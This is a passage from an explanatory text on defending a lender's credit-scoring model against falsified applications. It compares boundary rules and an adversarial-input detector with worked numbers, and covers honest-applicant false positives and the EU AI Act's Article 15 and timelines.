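If the rules stop a share $p$ of the 200 and the detector catches a share $q$ of what passes them, the number let through is

$$200\,(1-p)(1-q) = 200 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 64.$$

Removing the rules from the full system lets 96 more applications through, while removing the detector lets through only 16 more. The detector alone stops 40 applications, but the rules also stop 24 of those. Without the rules, the detector would have to catch 68% of the applications designed to evade it to match the full system.

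The calculation assumes that the detector does equally well on applications that pass the rules, which is probably too optimistic. The rules remove impossible values and odd combinations, which are also the easiest for a detector to notice. Most of the lies that remain look ordinary. If the detector catches only 10% of these, the two layers let 72 through. If it catches none, they let 80 through, which is still half as many as the detector alone.

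If the 40 applications that the detector catches are instead all ones that the rules miss, only 40 get through. This might happen if the rules check income while the detector looks for one phone used under many names. The lender can measure the overlap by running both layers on the same test applications and counting how many each one catches that the other misses.

The rules also need an adaptive test, because comparing a detector under adaptive attack with rules that nobody has tried to evade would be unfair. Suppose half of the 120 applicants stopped by the rules learn to get past them by refusing the payroll lookup. The rules then stop 60, and the combined system lets through $140 \times 0.8 = 112$. This is still fewer than the 160 that detection alone lets through, but the advantage has shrunk from 96 applications to 48.

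Adding rules also inconveniences more honest applicants. On its own, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest applications flags 998 of them a month. If the rules wrongly stop another 0.5% before the detector runs, the total rises to about 1,492. Under the original assumptions, the lender would therefore inconvenience about five more honest applicants for each extra altered application it stopped. That may be acceptable if the lender asks those applicants for a payslip, but it is harder to justify if the lender refuses them.

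### The case for detection alone

A detector alone stops altered applications only if staff act on its alarms. If the lender just logs them, the 40 altered applications that the detector caught still get loans. If staff do act, honest applicants face delays, and most alarms are false when altered inputs are this rare. Some lenders may still prefer a detector alone because rules can reject honest customers, but some rules never reject anyone, such as those that fetch the number of open accounts from the credit bureau or recalculate the instalment.

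Speed is a better argument for a detector. A detector such as FeatureLens needs no access to the model, so a lender that rents its model from another company could add one without waiting for that company. Negotiating access to payroll records would probably take much longer. A detector is therefore a reasonable temporary measure, although the lender could deploy many boundary rules just as quickly. After installing the detector, the lender still has to set the threshold, test the detector with attacks, find staff to review alarms and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

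Detection is most useful where nobody can write rules for the input. No list of permitted pixel values separates a genuine payslip photograph from a forged one, so a detector may be the only automatic check on the picture. The lender can still check the income on the payslip against the employer's records. If it uses an agent to read letters, the lender can also restrict what the agent may do after reading them. These measures don't depend on detecting the altered input, so they still work when the detector misses it.

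### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both prevention and detection. High-risk AI systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The solutions must suit the circumstances and risks. The system's instructions must also state its accuracy.

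The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement, so Article 15 doesn't clearly require every system to have both rules and a detector. But a lender with only a detector would probably have to explain why it wasn't appropriate to prevent attacks as well. That would be difficult if a simple source check could have stopped many of them. It is less clear whether an applicant who types a false income counts as an "unauthorised" outsider exploiting a weakness, because the lender invited that person to fill in the form.

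Article 15 deals with unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate attacks from natural changes in the data. A lender that tests its model on next year's applicants has tested it only for natural change, and still needs to test it against attackers.

These requirements don't yet apply to the lender. Annex III of the Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a lender's scoring model may be high-risk while a separate fraud detector isn't. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as safety components, apply from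 2 August 2028.

EU lawmakers postponed these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law presumes that a system meets the requirements if it follows the official harmonised standards. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A lender preparing for 2027 therefore can't rely on a finished official test for altered inputs, and will have to keep records of its own threat model, the attacks it tested and the results.

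The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which is guidance and not law, cautions that existing mitigations have limits and that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy, so an organisation has to decide whether robustness or accuracy matters more for its own use. The lender must therefore decide how many honest applicants it is willing to delay or refuse for each altered application it stops.
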